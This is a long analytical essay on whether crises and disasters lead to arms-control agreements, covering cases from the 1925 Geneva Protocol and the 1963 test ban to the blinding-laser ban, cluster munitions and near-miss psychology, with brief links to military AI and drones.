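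The Cuban missile crisis improved at least the tone of exchanges between Kennedy and Khrushchev on disarmament. Their letters of 28 October 1962, the day the crisis ended, turned from the missiles to disarmament, as quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *239. Editorial Note*. "Perhaps now, as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress," Kennedy wrote, naming a test ban as a priority. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis had made it possible to "solve a far simpler question", nuclear testing. He offered two or three inspections a year.

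Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, welcomed the offer but corrected a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had suggested accepting two to four inspections, but Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. The United States later came down to seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union stayed at three. The two leaders could not settle this difference even though they had just come close to nuclear war.

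A ban that allowed underground tests would not need inspectors. Britain and the United States had offered to negotiate a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, but the Soviet Union had refused. On 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis ended, the two countries presented a four-page *Draft treaty* (1962) that would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Soviet delegate rejected it that day, calling it an attempt to legalize underground testing, according to Reuters' *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals*. The next day Dean argued that such a treaty would not take long to negotiate, as the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) shows.

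Dean was proved right the following summer. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy gave a speech calling for a new attitude to the Soviet Union and announcing talks in Moscow, according to the U.S. Department of State's *328. Editorial Note*. On 2 July, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban covering the same three environments as the draft he had rejected. Negotiators met on 15 July and finished in ten days. Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that Khrushchev still refused to allow any inspections, and compared American assurances to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

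The Soviet Union accepted after the crisis what it had rejected before, but it took eight months to change its mind and had other reasons for doing so. Its quarrel with China was getting worse, and the American delegate, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty that would isolate the Chinese, who were about to test a nuclear bomb. The nuclear powers had also carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, so they had less need for further tests in the air.

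In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) stresses Germany instead. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb, and a treaty that prevented West Germany from testing in the atmosphere made one much less likely. In return, Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. Cameron still thinks the crisis mattered, because failure in Cuba had persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation did not work. The crisis probably made both leaders more eager to reach an agreement, while China, Germany and the dispute over inspections determined what they could agree on.

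The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, which continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because the most visible tests had stopped.

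### Close encounters at sea

The Cuban crisis was also followed by a large Soviet naval build-up, which brought Soviet ships into much closer contact with American ones, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Crews on both sides harassed each other with close passes, deliberate bumping and mock attacks. In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past the carrier *Essex*, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) misdates the *Walker* collisions to May 1968.

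The United States proposed talks in March 1968, after the collisions but before the bomber crash. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That month a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean, and two Soviet sailors died. The collision may have influenced the Soviet decision, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

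Once the talks began, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to settle the text, away from political attention, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry. President Nixon's planned visit to Moscow gave them a deadline, and the two navies' representatives signed the agreement there on 25 May 1972.

Under the rules, ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision and must not disrupt the other side's formations. A ship watching another must not get in its way. Crews may not simulate attacks, fire objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. Each country must also warn of dangerous activity on the high seas. The rules do not limit the number of ships or where they may sail.

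Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. American-Soviet relations were improving at the time, which may explain some of the drop. The agreement faced a harder test in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. There were no serious incidents between the two fleets.

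The two navies also met every year to review complaints. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) shows how this helped the agreement survive bad relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the American vessel *Harlan County*. The US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to raise such complaints, and that a delay might let the Soviet side claim that the Americans had broken the agreement. The delegation went to Moscow as planned but declined most of the social events. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that both sides had changed their practices after complaints.

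The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement followed a series of collisions rather than a single crisis. The collisions endangered both navies, so each had something to gain from rules. Pedrozo doubts that a similar agreement would work with China, because fishing boats and coastguard vessels do much of the harassing there and a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover them.

### Chernobyl

The fastest case was a response to a civilian accident, the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Soviet leaders admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to tell others promptly about a nuclear accident that may affect them, and the other sets out how countries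 can request and provide help.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international cooperation, credits much of this speed to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had lawyers and engineers whom both sides in the Cold War trusted. The fallout had crossed many borders, and nobody could seriously dispute where it came from. The Soviet government was also becoming more open.

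The drafters could also build on earlier work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the IAEA had drawn up voluntary guidelines, published in 1984 and 1985, on emergency help and on sharing information about radiation that crosses borders. Government experts met in July 1986 and needed only four weeks to turn these guidelines into two treaties.

The Chernobyl disaster almost certainly helped bring about the conventions, since governments had been content with voluntary guidelines until then. But the conventions deal with what happens after an accident and do nothing to make reactors safer. A binding agreement on safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, did not open for signature until September 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. The convention on notification also left the reporting of nuclear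 weapons accidents voluntary, so even after Chernobyl governments did not have to disclose military secrets.

### Poison gas

Governments banned poison gas before anyone had used it on a large scale. In 1899, at The Hague, they prohibited projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gases, and in 1907 they repeated an older ban on poison in war. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine, and the wind carried the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany's defenders argued that the 1899 ban did not apply because a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain and France soon used gas as well, and by 1918 it had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers.

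The horror of gas warfare was not enough to produce a new ban quickly. Five powers signed one in Washington in 1922, but it never took effect because France objected to the rules on submarines in the same treaty. The Geneva Protocol followed on 17 June 1925, ten years after the gas attack at Ypres. It bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture or storage. Many countries joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind, which reduced the ban to little more than a promise not to use gas first. The United States, which had pressed for a ban on gas at the Geneva conference, did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

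The Geneva Protocol's record is mixed. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. In the Second World War the European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, but fear of retaliation explains their restraint at least as well as the protocol does.

Gas warfare returned in the Iran-Iraq war, when Iraq began using gas against Iranian troops in 1983. UN experts confirmed the use of gas in March 1984. In March 1988 an Iraqi gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed several thousand people. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use, opened for signature on 13 January 1993.

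Iraq's attacks gave urgency to negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty, which diplomats in Geneva had discussed since 1968. The United States announced in January 1984, before the UN experts reported, that it would present a full draft, and it did so in April. The obstacles began to clear only in 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the United States gave up its demand to keep a right of retaliation. The end of the Cold War probably contributed more to the convention than the attack on Halabja, for which Iraq received very little punishment at the time.

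A narrower response came much sooner. In June 1985, 15 months after the UN finding, a group of mostly Western countries began coordinating controls on exports of the chemicals that Iraq had been buying. They could do this without a treaty or Iraq's consent.

The convention has achieved far more than the protocol. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. The convention also shows how fast governments can act in a crisis when a treaty already exists. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Syria joined the convention 24 days after the attack. International inspectors oversaw the destruction of its declared stocks, but later investigations found that Syrian forces had kept or made some chemical weapons and used them again.

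### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, many of which fail to explode and can kill people years later. Armed forces have used them since the Second World War. American aircraft dropped more than 200 million of the small bombs on Laos between 1964 and 1973. Several governments proposed restrictions in the 1970s without success.

In the summer of 2006 Israel fired perhaps four million cluster submunitions into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah, most in the last three days before the ceasefire of 14 August. UN officials estimated that as many as a million had not exploded. In November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that now deals with autonomous weapons, could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced it would organize talks elsewhere. In February 2007, 46 governments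 met in Oslo and promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008 and opened it for signature in Oslo on 3 December, 28 months after the ceasefire.

The war in Lebanon gave campaigners a recent, well-documented example, and the timing of Norway's decision suggests that it helped. But Belgium had already banned cluster munitions in February 2006, and Norway had suspended their use that June, before the war. Campaigners also had a method and much of the wording for the new treaty from 1997, when a similar group of governments and charities produced a treaty against landmines outside the UN talks.

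The Oslo process was quick partly because no participant had a veto and the countries most determined to keep the weapon did not take part. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined the resulting convention. It has more than 110 members, which by the end of 2023 had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022, including some that the United States supplied to Ukraine, and in 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

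### The war scare of 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of a surprise attack, and Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk-reduction centres and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. Some accounts connect these events, holding that the scare drove President Reagan to seek peace.

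There is something to this. Reagan wrote in his diary a week after the exercise that Soviet leaders seemed truly afraid of an attack and that someone ought to reassure them. In January 1984 he gave a notably friendlier speech about the Soviet Union, and his memoirs describe his surprise at learning how much its leaders feared the United States. (The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 cannot have influenced him, because it stayed secret until after the Cold War.)

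Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. American intelligence reviewers took the Soviet alarm very seriously in 1990, while the historian Simon Miles has argued that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was imminent. Reagan's change of tone may have had other causes. He had met the Soviet ambassador in February 1983 to explore better relations, and that autumn he was deeply affected by *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war.

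The link between Able Archer and the INF Treaty is weak. Reagan had already proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, and talks began that month. On 23 November 1983, less than two weeks after Able Archer, the Soviet delegation walked out because the first new American missiles were arriving in Europe. Talks resumed only in March 1985, as Mikhail Gorbachev took power. He took the decisive step in February 1987, when he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles also restrict American missile defences. Gorbachev said that Chernobyl had affected his view of nuclear war, so the evidence for its influence on the treaty is at least as strong as the evidence for Able Archer's.

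Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

The scare may have helped the risk-reduction centres a little more, but they were not a new idea either, as Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had been promoting them since 1982. The centres exchange notices of missile tests and other activities that a rival might misread. Warner knew the value of such arrangements, having signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Navy secretary.

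The date of an agreement can wrongly suggest that a crisis prompted it. On 17 July 1984, eight months after the Able Archer exercise, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add fax machines to their hotline. Reagan had proposed the change in May 1983, after a study that Congress had ordered, and talks had opened in Moscow that August, three months before the exercise.

### How long the agreements took

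The lags below run from the named event to the day on which the agreement was signed or opened for signature.

| Starting event | Agreement | Lag | What existed before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas attack at Ypres, 22 April 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925 | 10 years 2 months | Hague bans of 1899 and 1907 |
| Castle Bravo test, 1 March 1954 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 9 years 5 months | No formal talks |
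| End of the Cuban crisis, 28 October 1962 | Hotline, 20 June 1963 | 8 months | Proposals from both sides |
| End of the Cuban crisis, 28 October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 9 months | Seven years of talks and a draft with the same scope |
| *Walker* collisions, May 1967 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 25 May 1972 | 5 years | General rules for avoiding collisions |
| End of Able Archer, 11 November 1983 | Risk-reduction centres, 15 September 1987 | 3 years 10 months | A proposal by US senators |
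| End of Able Archer, 11 November 1983 | INF Treaty, 8 December 1987 | 4 years 1 month | Two years of talks and an American offer |
| UN finding that Iraq had used gas, March 1984 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 13 January 1993 | 8 years 10 months | Talks since 1968 |
| Chernobyl explosion, 26 April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance, 26 September 1986 | 5 months | IAEA guidelines |
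| Chernobyl explosion, 26 April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 20 September 1994 | 8 years 5 months | Voluntary safety standards |
| Ceasefire in Lebanon, 14 August 2006 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 3 December 2008 | 2 years 4 months | Landmine treaty of 1997 as a model |

Agreements differ in how long they take to come into effect after signing. The hotline's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) took effect on the day it was signed, and so did the Incidents at Sea Agreement, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972). The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, more than four years after it opened for signature.

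The choice of starting point matters even more, as the two entries for the test ban show. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty was signed one day short of 18 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Chemical Weapons Convention was signed nearly 78 years after the gas attack at Ypres.

Agreements reached within a year of the event were narrow, and negotiators had most of the content ready. The hotline restricted no weapons, the test ban let the superpowers keep testing underground, and the two Chernobyl conventions apply only after an accident. Treaties that made rival powers destroy weapons and admit inspectors took at least four years from the event, even though talks had begun before it. The ban on cluster munitions was broad and fairly quick because its supporters went ahead without the main military powers.

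The crises seem to have mattered most when they removed a particular obstacle. After the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow stopped treating the hotline as part of a general disarmament plan, and after Chernobyl, governments that had been content with guidelines accepted a legal duty to report accidents. Fear did not resolve real conflicts of interest, such as the one over inspections on Soviet territory. These examples cannot show how often crises lead to agreements, because they are well known for the agreements that followed.

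## Agreements made before any disaster, and crises that produced none

A list of treaties that followed crises cannot show that crises cause treaties, because it omits the crises that produced no treaty and the treaties that no crisis preceded.

Suppose historians found ten agreements that rivals had reached within two years of a crisis, and five that they had reached in quieter periods. Crises would seem to help. But if there had been 100 crises and only 20 quiet periods, the success rate would be 10% after crises and 25% in quiet periods. If there had been 400 quiet periods, the second rate would be about 1%, and crises would look very helpful indeed. A fair test therefore needs four groups of cases:

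| | Rivals reached an agreement | No agreement, or a weak or late one |
|---|---|---|
| After a crisis or disaster | Hotline, Chernobyl conventions | False alarms of 1979 and 1980, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, aircraft collision of 2001, missile accident of 2022 |
| Without one | Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, ban on blinding lasers | Most weapons in most years |

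The US-China statement of 2024 on nuclear decisions may also belong with the agreements that needed no disaster.

Quiet periods without an agreement are the hardest to count, because nothing happened on any particular date. They are probably also the most common. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call arms control the exception in relations between states, which mostly compete in military technology without limits. Secrecy also makes counting harder. Until the 1990s, a historian outside the Soviet Union would not have known about the false alarm of September 1983.

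Crises were also so frequent in the Cold War that almost any treaty followed one. If crises occur at random, once every four years on average, there is a 53% chance that at least one falls in the three years before any given date. A crisis shortly before a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the crisis led to the treaty, unless other evidence connects the two.

The common belief that serious agreements come *only* after a crisis is easier to test, because one clear exception would refute it without any need to count the quiet periods. Its defenders can reply that the apparent exceptions were not serious, because governments gave up only what they did not want.

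### Antarctica, space and the seabed

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. There had been some friction but no disaster. In February 1952, for example, Argentines fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The main prompt was the International Geophysical Year of 1957-58, a scientific project for which the twelve countries ran research stations in Antarctica. The United States could see that the Soviet Union meant to stay, and in May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate.

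The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica, as well as all nuclear explosions. It also lets the original signatories inspect one another's stations at any time. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections, presumably because it had nothing to hide in Antarctica, while it was resisting inspections on its own territory in the test-ban talks. That supports the objection, since no country was giving up a base it needed. But the countries with territorial claims did give up the option of enlarging them while the treaty was in force. Britain and Argentina kept to the treaty even when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

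The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967, bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to land people on the Moon within a few years, and neither wanted the other to claim it. In October 1963 they had already supported a UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, a year after the Cuban missile crisis and 15 months after an American nuclear test in space, Starfish Prime, had damaged several satellites. The Antarctic Treaty is therefore a clearer example of an agreement made without prior harm.

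But the treaty fits the objection well. A bomb in orbit would have been more expensive and less accurate than a missile on the ground, and the treaty does not restrict missiles that only pass through space. The Soviet Union went on testing a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit. In November 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that this did not break the treaty. The ban may matter more now, because in 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied.

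The Seabed Treaty of 11 February 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. It began with a speech at the UN in November 1967, when Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, warned that new technology would let countries seize and arm the seabed. The Soviet Union proposed banning all military uses. The United States refused because it had listening devices on the seabed to detect Soviet submarines, and the final text allows them. Both countries gave up almost nothing, because they already had missiles on submarines, which could move and were much harder to find than a fixed launcher.

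By that standard, though, the 1963 hotline and test ban were not serious either. Scharre and Lamberth find that most of the successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective, but they warn against concluding that states never limit useful weapons.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 is a better exception to the common belief. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building missile defences, and they agreed to a limit of two sites each, later reduced to one. No accident or confrontation had prompted this. Both governments saw that the defences would be expensive and that the other side could overwhelm them by building more missiles. American support was already weak, and the programme had survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice-president broke a tie. Still, each country limited something it was spending heavily on, and the treaty lasted until the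 United States withdrew in 2002.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the best-documented case of governments prohibiting a weapon before armies had used it widely. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers as weapons against people. Doswald-Beck, who worked on the ban as a Red Cross lawyer, recalled in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Two more Swedish attempts failed in 1988, according to a legal memo reproduced by the ICRC.

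Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts, partly to answer the argument that it is better to be blinded than killed. The experts compared blindness with other battle injuries and studied its psychological effects. The diplomatic opening came in 1993, when France asked for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because of the harm that landmines were doing. Sweden insisted on wording that left room for a new protocol.

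By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers. Only the United States opposed having any protocol on the subject. Its delegate said the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted weapon that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these plans helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer treat the weapons as a distant prospect. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September, after a summer of argument inside the Pentagon, Perry announced that the United States would support a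 ban.

#### What the negotiators settled

The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September, and the chairman set aside only four half-days for lasers. China, which had not said whether it supported a protocol, announced that it was ready to negotiate.

The United States wanted to ban lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and much of the argument concerned those two words. France took them to cover only lasers with no other purpose, which would have exempted any weapon that could also damage a sensor. The ICRC pressed for a clearer definition, and the final text covers lasers for which blinding is the sole combat function or one of several.

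British and American delegates also feared that soldiers using ordinary range-finders might face war crimes charges if they blinded someone by accident. Germany replied that the victims mattered more than the possible defendants. The final protocol requires governments to take all feasible precautions and exempts incidental blinding. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that a production ban would require inspections, so the protocol bans only use and transfer. The conference adopted it on 13 October 1995.

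The Pentagon had already ordered the army to stop the Laser Countermeasure System on 5 October. Arkin reports that the system was expected to cost $250 million and that the army had awarded the first production contract only about a month earlier. Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its laser from sale.

#### Whether anyone wanted the weapon

A senior Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, said at the time that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. Crootof (2015) argues in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that states gave up no uniquely effective weapon, because a laser that dazzles an enemy briefly can often do the same job. States also kept a large exemption for lasers aimed at optical equipment. A laser fired at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars, and Doswald-Beck had to argue that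 the exemption did not permit this.

But Lodal's statement is hard to reconcile with Arkin's account, which notes that the US Army, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had all drawn up requirements for small laser weapons by 1992. Some soldiers clearly wanted the weapons, and their civilian superiors decided they could do without them. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* suggests one reason. The ICRC warned that the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so any advantage for rich countries would not last. An army could reasonably prefer that nobody had them. The objection is therefore about half right, since governments gave up a weapon that was useful but replaceable.

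Some harm did precede the ban. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported the ICRC's account of an American soldier who was blinded during the 1991 Gulf War by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while he was looking through a range-finder. One reported injury is hardly a disaster, and it does not seem to have driven the talks. Earlier suffering from gas and landmines probably did more, which is partly why the campaign did not need a laser disaster. The cover of the ICRC's campaign brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and the conference took place because of landmine victims.

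As of 2015, according to Crootof, no country had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch saw the ban on these lasers as a model for autonomous weapons. Crootof disagreed, because armed forces already use autonomous weapons, which can react faster than any person, and governments could not agree on what a ban would cover. She associates a dozen features with successful bans, and found that only one, an active public campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The September 2026 text has since made the definition less of an obstacle, but it did not reduce the weapons' usefulness.

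### Crises that produced no agreement

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to better equipment at NORAD but to no new agreement with Moscow. A 1971 agreement already required each country to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and the detection could create a risk of nuclear war. Relations were also very bad by the summer of 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the US Senate had put aside a treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers. Above all, US officials saw the alarms as a fault in their own equipment, which they could repair on their own.

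The Three Mile Island accident also led to no treaty. In March 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and about 140,000 people left their homes, although very little radiation escaped. The Option Space argues that there was no treaty because the accident revealed failings that the United States could correct by itself. American regulators tightened the rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. In 1982 the IAEA began sending safety teams to reactors, but only in countries that asked for them. After Chernobyl, the American industry's inspection body became the model for an international one.

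Fukushima is harder to explain in this way. The March 2011 accident in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require upgrades at old reactors, but in February 2015 the members settled for a declaration with no legal force. One reason may be that governments had already closed the most obvious gaps after Chernobyl by agreeing rules on warning and assistance, so the remaining agreements were harder to reach.

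#### The collision near Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The two countries had signed an agreement to hold talks on maritime safety in 1998, but it did not say how pilots should behave when their aircraft met. They did not adopt rules for such encounters until September 2015, more than 14 years after the collision, and those rules are not legally binding.

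The United States and the Soviet Union took about five years to agree on rules after the *Walker* collisions, even though each regularly watched the other's forces at close range and both benefited from rules that made this safer. In 2001 American planes patrolled off China's coast, while China could do little of the kind near the United States. Beijing wanted the flights to end, and agreeing to rules for conducting them safely would have looked like accepting them.

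#### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the accident two days later, blaming a technical malfunction, and dismissed three air force officers that August. India refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation.

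A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but it does not cover cruise missiles, and they did not extend it after the accident. Advance notice would not have prevented an unplanned launch. A duty to report one immediately would have been more useful, without restricting any weapon. This is probably the clearest missed opportunity among these cases.

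#### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it was larger than earlier research rockets and resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was. Relations with Washington were good, and the Russians soon saw that the rocket was heading away from their territory.

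In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed to share warning data. In June 2000, five years and four months after the alarm, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where Russian and American officers would watch for launches together. Officials argued over taxes and legal liability for years, then relations deteriorated, and the centre never opened.

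Yet the two countries had shown that such a centre could work. At the end of 1999, when many people feared that computers would fail as the year changed to 2000, Russian officers went to Colorado and watched missile-warning data beside their American counterparts for several weeks. Both governments acted before anything had gone wrong because they knew exactly when the danger would arrive, whereas the permanent centre had no such deadline.

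### Crises that speeded up arming

The table also does not show that a crisis can change a great deal without producing an agreement. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Washington responded by speeding up its missile programmes and creating a new agency for advanced military research. That December, NATO agreed to accept American medium-range missiles in Europe. Some of them went to Turkey, where they became one of Khrushchev's grievances in the Cuban crisis.

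Diplomacy continued after Sputnik. In November 1958, ten countries from the two blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks, but the talks ended after about six weeks without an agreement.

The Cuban crisis led to both agreements and an arms build-up. Soon after it ended, a senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and about 1,500 ten years later, more than the United States. Some of these missiles were already in development before the crisis, so the crisis cannot explain the whole increase. But a researcher who recorded only the hotline and the test ban would conclude that the crisis had made both countries more cautious, and would miss the largest change in their forces.

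Recent wars have clearly led militaries to acquire drones faster. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of its military in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. When Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to speed up drone purchases in July 2025, he cited the share of casualties in Ukraine caused by drones. These governments themselves give the war as their reason.

The evidence is weaker for AI, because drones don't necessarily use it. The reported number of Maven users grew sharply in the months after the first strikes on Iran, but the Pentagon had been expanding the system for years, and much of the Pentagon's planning concerns China. The Iran war probably made commanders more confident in software that had helped them strike so many targets so quickly. If so, the Minab strike influenced them less than the strikes on the other thousand or so targets that first day.

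### Why near-misses teach so little

A near-miss reveals a danger without the deaths, but people can learn from it only if they know it happened. The US military's official list contains 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist, says the list is inaccurate and omits important events.

The public may know about an accident without knowing how serious it was. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An official safety engineer wrote in 1969 that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding, but his memo became public only in 2013. Chatham House argues that such secrecy protects organizations from blame but also stops them from learning. It gives the United States some credit for openness. After mishandling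 six nuclear warheads in 2007, the US Air Force changed its procedures, for instance by requiring placards on stored weapons.

#### Experiments on near-misses

People who know about a near-miss may still draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

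In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near-misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Participants who knew of near-misses felt safer, though they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the chance of failure. Better statistics might therefore not be enough to make officials more careful.

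Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin that included members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had escaped flood damage by luck bought less insurance than those without that experience, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

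A near-miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier event as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Roughly speaking, Senators Hart and Goldwater saw the false alarms of 1980 as disasters that did not occur, while Congress's auditors saw them as disasters that almost happened.

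These experiments used imagined situations, and nobody has run them on people in charge of nuclear weapons. It is also reasonable to gain some confidence when a safeguard works, but it is a mistake to ignore how often it is needed. Suppose an official expects one serious false alarm every ten years, with a 10% chance that nobody will catch it. The risk of disaster is then about 1% a year. Now suppose that serious false alarms occur twice a year and that people catch every one. Even if this record persuades the official to lower the chance of missing one from 10% to 2%, the yearly risk is about 4%, four times the original estimate.

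## What a crisis needs to produce an agreement, and what military AI has

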